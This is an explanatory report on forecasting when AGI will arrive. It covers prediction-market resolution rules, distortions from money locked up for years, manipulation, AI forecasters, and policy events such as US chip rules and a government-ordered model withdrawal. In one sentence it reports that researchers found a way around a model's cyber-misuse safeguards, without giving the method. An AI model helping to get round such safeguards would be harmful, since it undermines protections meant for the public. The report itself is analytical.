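Public mood can still affect a timeline estimate by changing policy. Unless it comes with new evidence about what AI can do, public fear is a reason to forecast a later date, although people tend to assume the opposite. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if governments leave developers alone and 20% if they impose a serious slowdown. With a 10% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%. If public fear raises the chance of a slowdown to 30%, the overall probability falls to 41%.

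## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Unlike surveys, prediction markets and forecasting platforms penalize people for being wrong. Markets have people stake money on their answers, and platforms score their accuracy.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a Brazilian guide, describes a market on the American exchange Kalshi about which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. In mid-August the price for Anthropic's Claude implied a chance of about 66%. A trader who thought the true chance was 75% could buy "Yes" at 66 cents and expect to make 9 cents per contract. A trader who thought it was 55% could buy "No" at 34 cents and expect to make 11. Such trades move the price until the money on the two sides balances, so the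 price is roughly an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each is willing to stake.

Metaculus, the best-known forecasting platform that doesn't use money, has volunteers enter a probability or a whole distribution. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the platform scores them to reward accuracy and to encourage them to revisit old forecasts. This works only if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses both meet this condition, so someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a worse score from reporting any other number. The platform's headline number, the community prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

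### The rules behind each AGI date

A prediction market cannot settle bets on "AGI arrives" without written conditions for what counts as AGI. These conditions are called resolution criteria, and they differ greatly between AGI questions.

Metaculus has two main ones. To count as "weakly general", a single AI system must:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019
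- score 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT
- learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

To count as "general", a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a model car from written instructions, average 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

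On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the second set of rules. Another Manifold question, *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, has a different list, which includes expert-level performance in at least five fields. A third, *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, only describes a system that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much as a person can.

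The real-money contracts depend on an announcement rather than a test. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces a Kalshi contract that pays if any company officially states that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has a version limited to OpenAI, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists a similar contract on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange.

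| Question | Listed by | When | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | July to October 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| General AI | Metaculus | July to October 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| General AI, same rules | Manifold | April 2026 | Mean 2036 |
| AGI by 2030, list of conditions | Manifold | May 2026 | 50% |
| AGI before 2030, loose description | Manifold | April 2025 | 61% |
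| Any company announces AGI (Kalshi) | Solflare | June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | Solflare | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Polymarket) | ClearMarket | June 2026 | 12% before 2027 |

The Kalshi price implies a 64% chance that a company will announce AGI before 2029, which is different from the chance that AGI will exist by then. A company could announce AGI without having built it, or build it without calling it AGI. Kalshi's traders gave 71% to an announcement by any company before 2030, but two months earlier they had given only 44% to one by OpenAI. Some of that 27-point gap presumably reflects OpenAI's serious rivals, and some may reflect small firms that would announce AGI for publicity.

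Sarma and colleagues argue that written criteria probably make these dates too early, because an AI can meet narrow criteria more easily than broad ones. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the market's creator won't feel comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI, though only seven people had traded on it. But some of the rules make the date later. An AI that beats people at every desk job would still fail Metaculus's general question if it couldn't build the model car. Someone also has to run all the tests on one system, and companies have little financial incentive to teach their best models to play a 1984 Atari game.

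In a separate Metaculus question, the median forecaster expects superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This isn't a formal contradiction, because different people answered the two questions and medians don't strictly add. But a superintelligence that arrives before general AI makes sense only if "general AI" means passing Metaculus's particular list of tests.

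Platforms can show different dates for questions with identical rules. Manifold's copy of Metaculus's general question gave 2036 when Metaculus was at about 2033. Manifold displays a mean, which a long right tail pulls later than the median Metaculus displays, so the two crowds may not have disagreed.

### How the Metaculus date has moved

Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, a shift of about 37 years. The starting point is uncertain, because people who followed one of the AGI questions noted a median of 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. The size of the shift therefore depends on the question and the month.

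The recent history is clearer. The rows below come from copies of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), except the December value, which Manifold (2025) recorded.

| When | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Mid-2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
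| 24 December 2025 | May 2033 | not recorded |
| By June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| July to October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The latest median is only seven months later than the one from early 2025, because it moved about three years later during 2025 and then most of the way back. But the middle half of the distribution has narrowed from 11.5 years to 8.5, with the early end moving about a year and a half later and the late end a year and a half earlier.

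Many individual forecasters revised their dates in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the published dates of well-known forecasters and finds that several, including Dario Amodei, moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone on the chart who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. The Metaculus crowd was reading the same news as these forecasters, and probably their writing too, so its movement adds little independent support to theirs. All the values in the table also predate METR's November study of Anthropic, and the current median may well be earlier.

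### Money locked up for years

Traders correct a prediction market's price only if they can profit from doing so, and that incentive can be far too weak when a question takes ten years to resolve.

Suppose a contract pays out in ten years and earns no interest, while a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is then worth 1/1.05¹⁰ = $0.61 today. If the trader thinks the chance is 50%, a Yes contract is worth 0.5 × $0.61 = $0.31, and so is a No contract. The trader buys Yes only below $0.31, and buys No only when Yes costs more than $0.69. Between those prices the trader has no reason to buy either contract, so a market could stay at 65% for years even if every trader in it believed the chance was 50%.

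More generally, let p be the trader's probability and d the value today of a dollar at resolution. The trader leaves the price alone anywhere between

p × d and 1 − (1 − p) × d.

The gap between these is 1 − d, whatever the trader believes.

| Trader's belief | Wait | Interest on the position | Prices that attract no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | None | $0.48 to $0.52 |
| 50% | 5 years | None | $0.39 to $0.61 |
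| 50% | 10 years | None | $0.31 to $0.69 |
| 10% | 10 years | None | $0.06 to $0.45 |
| 50% | 10 years | 4% | $0.45 to $0.55 |

The problem in the fourth row is the most worrying one for contracts on unlikely events. A few enthusiasts could keep the price of a ten-year contract at 40 cents while everyone else thought the chance was 10%, because betting against them would earn less than a savings account.

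Paying interest on positions mostly fixes this, as the last row shows. In 2024, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash, initially at about 4% a year. Polymarket followed in 2025 with a 4% annual reward, but only on selected long-running markets. Manifold, which uses play money, has at times lent traders back part of their stake. Traders can also sell before resolution, which helps if they expect others to agree with them soon. An AGI contract normally pays Yes holders as soon as the event happens, while No holders have to wait for the deadline. This discourages betting on No in particular, which tends to push prices up.

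Most AGI contracts end by 2030, so the distortion in current prices should be only a few cents on Kalshi, but that is enough to make some readings misleading. Kalshi's prices for an announcement by any company rise by 7 points between the "before 2029" and "before 2030" contracts, but by only 2 points between the "before 2030" and "before 2031" ones. Taken literally, these prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement in 2029 if there has been none before then (7 out of 36), and a 7% chance in 2030 if there has still been none (2 out of 29). It is hard to think of a view of AI progress that would produce this drop. A trader who thinks the 73-cent contract is worth 80 cents would earn about 2% a year, before interest, if the money came back only at the end of 2030. Few people will bother to trade for that return, so the difference between neighbouring contracts is not a reliable estimate of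 the probability for a particular year.

Forecasters on Metaculus don't tie up any money, but their reward for accuracy is just as distant. The site's question about general AI stays open until December 2199, and forecasters who predict 2060 can expect to wait decades for their points.

### Thin trading, manipulation and who takes part

Traders bet far more money on AI companies than on AGI. By June 2026, ClearMarket showed $78,000 in total trading on Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI. By late October, traders had put $6 million into a single contract on the timing of Anthropic's share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* mentions nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model. Even these sums are small next to betting on sport, which made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly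 volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

Thinly traded markets can still produce sensible prices. In April, traders on Kalshi put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 at 15%, and in June, traders on Polymarket put it at 12%. If a 15% chance is spread evenly over eight and a half months, about 12% is left when seven months remain, so the two exchanges agreed almost exactly. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows that the previous year's contract also ended at a sensible price, a tenth of a cent, with about 1,000 traders and $358,000 in volume.

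Manipulation is a more serious concern. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with a stake in AI companies may want to move prices to influence what others believe, and that markets with little trading and distant resolution dates are the easiest targets. The Korea Times gives a possible valuation for Anthropic of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Moving a market with $78,000 in total volume would cost very little compared with the value of even a tiny share of the company.

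The standard reply to concerns about manipulation is that pushing a price away from its true value creates a profit for anyone who pushes it back, which attracts informed traders. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this in the laboratory in 2006 by paying some traders to distort the price, and found that the market was no less accurate. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a larger field experiment for *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), placing random bets on 817 Manifold markets. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later. They faded more in markets with many traders and where people could check the price against an outside estimate. AGI contracts have few traders and no agreed outside estimate, and they tie up money for years, so the standard reply is weakest for them. A sudden move in a small AGI market without any news is probably best ignored.

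Insiders may also trade. Drew describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who only wants an accurate price. That is right for contracts on a model's release date. In an AGI contract, though, an insider's advantage would be knowing what the company plans to announce, which is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive than for predicting the announcement.

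The last problem is who takes part. Sarma and colleagues suspect that technologists are overrepresented, and different groups can give very different answers to the same question. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters, using Metaculus's definition of AGI in 2022, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. The gap of almost two decades reflects both the different forecasters and the year between the forecasts, which included the release of ChatGPT.

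That doesn't show that the generalists were right and the technologists biased, because the 33 superforecasters had little expertise in AI, and some of their predictions about computing power had already failed by the time 80,000 Hours reviewed them. Enthusiasm among forecasters is a problem only if it makes their forecasts wrong.

### What interest rates imply

Bond markets don't have the problem of thin trading. In early 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In a standard model,

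r = δ + x + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, δ is how impatient people are, x is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

With δ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. The median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, based on only 35 responses. Growth at that level would add 5.4 percentage points to the rate. If it lasted for the final 20 years of a 30-year bond, the average rate over the bond's life would rise by 3.6 points. Thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded only about 1.5% in early 2023, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within decades.

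Yields had risen to around 2.5% by 2025. If investors gave the fast-growth scenario a probability of about a quarter, yields would rise by roughly that much (0.25 × 3.6 = 0.9 points). Heavy government borrowing could cause the same rise even if investors ignored AI, so the yield alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Critics also doubt that the market would correct itself. An investor who thinks rates are too low has to bet against long-term bonds and perhaps wait a decade, which is the locked-money problem on a much larger scale. An investor who expects extinction would gain nothing from winning that bet. Expectations about AI could even push rates down rather than up, because people who expect AI to replace their wages might save more now to own some of the machines.

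The evidence fits the original argument poorly. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple model, that would mean the releases made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, which seems odd. Investors may have reacted that way, or the model may leave out something important, such as the extra saving. Low rates are decent evidence that bond investors as a group weren't confidently expecting explosive growth, but they are very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, especially if it could arrive some years before growth takes off.

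### AI forecasters

Some of the best short-term forecasters are now AI systems. The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic and political statistics. The AI answers before the outcomes are known, so it can't have memorised them. Hindustan Times reports that a July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested AI systems had matched superforecasters.

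The investment firm Bridgewater built one of the earlier systems to report such a result. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how several AI agents search the news independently and each produce a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. A final step pushes the combined probability away from 50%, because language models hedge too much.

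The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Its forecasts combined with the prices were more accurate than the prices alone. This can happen when the two make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen, and the market gave them 90% and 50% while the AI gave them 50% and 80%. The market's Brier score is 0.13 and the AI's is a slightly worse 0.145, but the average of their forecasts scores 0.106.

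*AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed claims that AI can match top human forecasters and found them inconclusive. For instance, one near-tie with superforecasters came from two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, where later information can leak into an AI's searches. The review called for live tournaments. On 5 September 2026, an AI won one, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his AI, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, but the win and the ForecastBench result together are good evidence that AI can match top human forecasters over a few months.

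Predicting when AGI will arrive requires forecasting years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in such long-range forecasts, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly. Anyone can still get an AI forecast on a long-range question. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes using Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will forecast almost any question, to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

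Prediction markets also handle conditional questions badly, such as how a licensing law would change the date of AGI, because the exchange has to refund everyone if the condition is never met. AIs don't have this problem, but Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters. Separating cause from correlation is even harder, since governments might pass a licensing law because AGI looked close. The institute is testing this with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

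These systems may help least with forecasting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year, and cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts see nothing wrong with the method, because advances in AI are correlated and many missed forecasts may amount to one piece of bad luck. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates fails for AI, though it works in almost every other field. Telling an AI to assume a fast timeline doesn't solve the problem, because the AI raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what such a timeline would lead to.

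Better forecasters might not narrow the range of predicted AGI dates much. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film revenues. The essay argues that a small gain in sport is impressive because leagues design it to be unpredictable, and gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will eventually far surpass people. But if the date of AGI depends on discoveries and political decisions that nobody can foresee, even an excellent forecaster would give a wide range. An AI forecaster that searches the web will also probably find the Metaculus date, so its forecast wouldn't be a fully independent check on that date.

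## Policy documents

Government documents seldom give a date for AGI, and the dates they do give usually come from someone else. Forecasters mainly need these documents to judge the assumption behind other people's dates that nobody will deliberately slow AI development. The documents fall into four types, which deserve very different weight.

| Type of document | What it can change in a forecast | Main reason to discount it |
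|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Who can get chips, or when a company can release a model | Officials may not enforce the rule, or may reverse it |
| Budgets and strategies | The chance that a government will act later | A strategy without money costs little to write |
| Official assessments | The date itself, if the assessors did their own analysis | Many repeat surveys and market prices |
| Company submissions to governments | The weight given to a company's stated expectations | The company wants something from the reader |

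### The assumption of no slowdown

A forecaster can allow for a slowdown with any cause in the same way as for one caused by public fear. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown is 20% likely, the overall probability is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%.

With these numbers, each 10-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers the total by 4 points. If a slowdown is more than 25% likely, the total is below 50% and the median falls after the date. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is impossible would report 60%, and one who thinks it is 50% likely would report 40%, even if they agree on all the technical questions.

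The calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely however fast AI is improving, which is doubtful, because rapid progress is what would alarm a government. Suppose the 60% is the chance that AI is on a fast path and will reach AGI by the date unless somebody intervenes, while on the slow path it won't arrive by then. If a slowdown on the fast path prevents AGI from arriving by the date two-thirds of the time, the chance of AGI given a slowdown is 20%, as in the original calculation. But if governments intervene only on the fast path, and the overall chance of a slowdown is still 20%, the overall probability of AGI by the date drops to 47%.

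In that example, AGI arrives by the date in only 50% of the futures without a slowdown (40 out of 80), because that group excludes some of the fastest futures. "If nobody intervened" and "in the futures where nobody turns out to intervene" are therefore different conditions. Forecasters who assume no slowdown seldom say which they mean.

### Chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Many Chinese developers responded by renting the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, or several linked ones, providing companies based in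 China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level. A model trained with a tenth as many operations would still take about a year. The limit is therefore low enough to affect the training of any leading Chinese model on rented American chips.

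It also applies to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says an operator needs a licence to start using installed chips for a restricted customer. Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

Moonshot, a Beijing company that trains its models mostly on rented overseas chips, has released a major model every six months. One person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally follow in January 2027. The same person thought it might be delayed until the middle of that year.

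If each release brings the same improvement, doubling the interval between releases halves the rate of progress, so a company that started six months behind the leaders would be 12 months behind a year later. But the doubling reported in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) is one anonymous estimate of what a complete cut-off would do, and the article also reports that BIS will review licence requests case by case. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe, though the rule also covers data centres there.

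A forecaster could easily overestimate the rule's effect on another Chinese developer, Z.AI, whose GLM-5.5 model was due in November and is late. A source told Reuters that the delay was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule might delay the model further, but it can't have caused a delay that began before it took effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the blocking affects updates to existing models soonest, while the loss of computing power mostly affects the large training runs behind new flagships.

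The rule should barely change when the first AGI arrives anywhere in the world, because the leading companies are American and keep their chips. It matters much more for when a Chinese company will reach a given level, though that effect may reverse over time. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips. The Straits Times carried the report as *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The consultant Paul Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

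A forecaster also has to guess whether the rule will last, and US chip rules have changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Anyone who cut their estimate of foreign computing power when the rule was issued would have adjusted for a system that never operated. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export some chips to China. Ten months later, the agency tightened the rules on renting them.

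The new rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and had backed a bill to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. If the rule would delay a Chinese model by six months and has a 60% chance of surviving, the expected delay is 3.6 months.

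### Controls on releases

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cybersecurity abilities. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

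Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. ordering the company to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things.

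The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

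The disclaimer about licensing was accurate but easy to misread. It limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but not their existing powers over exports, which they used against Anthropic. A forecaster who took it as a promise not to interfere would have given a forced withdrawal almost no chance.

Nineteen days matter very little to a forecast that covers decades. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 11% in that time. Anthropic had already built the models, so the withdrawal changed when people could use them, not when the capability first existed. Release controls matter more for questions that require public access, such as the LEAP survey's question about AGI, which counts only commercially available systems. A long ban on foreign employees could also delay the capability, because AI companies use their best models for research.

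The episode should modestly raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a slowdown. It shows that the American government can take a leading model off the market within hours. But the government reversed itself in under three weeks, and its published terms concern security and access and don't limit how fast Anthropic can train its next model.

Outsiders have little other evidence, because the government has never published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes. The framework was also still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with older export rules, under which officials published thresholds such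 as encryption key length and kept only their methods classified. So if a company launches a model two months late, a forecaster can't know whether the training went badly or officials were still testing the model.

Drafts are weaker evidence than signed orders. Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Anyone who had added that time to a forecast of release dates would have had to subtract two months within weeks.

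### Budgets and strategies

Money and staff are a better sign of commitment than a strategy's wording, because a government has to give up something else to provide them. The June order looks weak by that test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing funds. The Treasury had to set up a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that already tests frontier models, is underfunded and has no confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council.

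This makes a deliberate slowdown by the American government less likely in the near term, since it hasn't paid for the staff to run a demanding licensing system. Three days after the order, Trump also issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. A government that wants the newest models for itself has a reason not to stop companies from building them. (Underfunding could also have the opposite effect on release dates, if a small team has to review every model and companies wait for it.)

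The wording of official documents can mislead anyone who searches them for signs of what governments expect. American officials have mostly just renamed the AI industry "superintelligence". BIS (2026) announced its November rule as a measure on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", which are ordinary AI chips and servers. VOA, an American government broadcaster, explains that superintelligence is "commonly referred to as artificial intelligence or AI". A count of mentions of superintelligence in American documents would show a sharp rise in 2026, and someone relying on it might wrongly conclude that officials now expect superintelligence soon.

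### Official assessments and company submissions

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of about 30 countries, is the nearest thing to an official international view. The 2026 edition, published in February, gives no date for AGI. The experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI starts to accelerate AI research. The report is therefore evidence against the claim that mainstream experts rule out rapid progress. It does little to change a forecaster's median date for AGI, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 could both accept its conclusions.

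Reports that do give dates often take them from other sources. RAND is not a government body, but Sarma and colleagues wrote their RAND review largely for American policymakers, and they take their dates from the survey of AI authors, Metaculus and compute-based models. They note that all three have moved towards earlier dates, and treat the agreement between "independent methods" as strengthening the case. The methods are only partly independent, and they acknowledge elsewhere that shared social networks can produce correlated errors. They rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one.

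Policy documents, like news reports, make old forecasts look new by repeating them. In early 2026, RAND repeated the 2023 survey's median of 2047, and a government department that cites RAND for that figure next year will be repeating opinions more than three years old. A forecaster should trace each forecast in a policy document to its original source and count it only once, using that source's date.

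Companies also include forecasts in their submissions to governments. In March 2025, Anthropic responded to a request for advice on a national AI plan. It told the White House that it expected powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. It also recommended stronger controls on chip exports and a large increase in electricity supply for AI. A short timeline makes both recommendations more persuasive than a long one would.

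Anthropic may well have believed the date, since its leaders gave similar ones elsewhere. A forecaster who has already counted those statements therefore learns almost nothing new from the submission. But the submission puts the company's definition and date in writing, which makes the prediction easier to check than one made in an interview. If an official later repeats the date in a speech or strategy, the forecast is still Anthropic's.

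### When forecasts change policy

Forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computing power on chips. The industry then adopted it as a plan, and Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. A forecast that AGI will arrive early could work the same way by attracting money and talented researchers.

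A forecast that AI will arrive early can also lead governments to adopt policies that make the forecast wrong. thezvi quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and then argued that this made it urgent to pause or slow development. If governments took that advice, no such AI would arrive in 2027.

Forecasts are hard to score fairly when governments act on them. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by a certain date and another gives it 10%. Governments read the first forecast and halt the largest training runs, and the date passes without AGI. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.01, so the second forecaster scores far better, even if the first was right about the technology and the second was wrong.

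Forecasters can avoid this by making the forecast conditional on no slowdown, so that it is not scored if one happens. They then have to define a slowdown in advance, because otherwise they could blame any failed forecast on policy. The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 presumably shouldn't count, but a six-month licensing delay might. A usable definition could be an order or agreement that stops the leading companies from increasing their training compute for at least six months.

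Even with a good definition, the scoring is biased. In the earlier example, governments intervene only on the fast path. AGI would arrive by the date in 60% of futures if nobody intervened, but it arrives in only 50% of the futures without intervention, which are the only ones that can be scored. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 60% would therefore look overconfident.

An unconditional forecast should include the effect of publishing it, if enough people will read it. Suppose the 60% and 20% from before still hold, and the chance of a slowdown is 0.4 times the probability that a very influential forecaster publishes. Publishing 60% then makes a slowdown 24% likely, which lowers the true probability to about 50%. Publishing 52% makes a slowdown about 21% likely and the true probability 52%, so that forecast is consistent with its own effects. Nobody knows how large this influence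 really is, and for most forecasters it is close to zero.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking directly how timelines would change under different policies, partly because officials can't do much with a probability that takes their own decisions as given. They also want governments to decide in advance what would trigger a revision of their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. If governments published triggers that committed them to slowing development, forecasters could base the chance of a slowdown on measurements of AI's abilities instead of guessing it separately. Scoring forecasters on when each trigger would be met would also test their technical judgement fairly, because the trigger would come before the policy changed anything.

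## How forecasts made for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Many forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries have come due, and most were too low, though forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

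The table includes some forecasts for later years that are already out of date. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days to solve, and Cybench is a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

| Who | When | What | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summer 2025 | Top FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
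| Public | Spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters | 2025 or 2026 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | Top FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
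| LEAP experts | August to September 2025 | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by end of 2027 | 10% | Riemann hypothesis proved, November 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Year AI solves a problem of that kind | 2054 | 2026 |
| 421 survey respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Top FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
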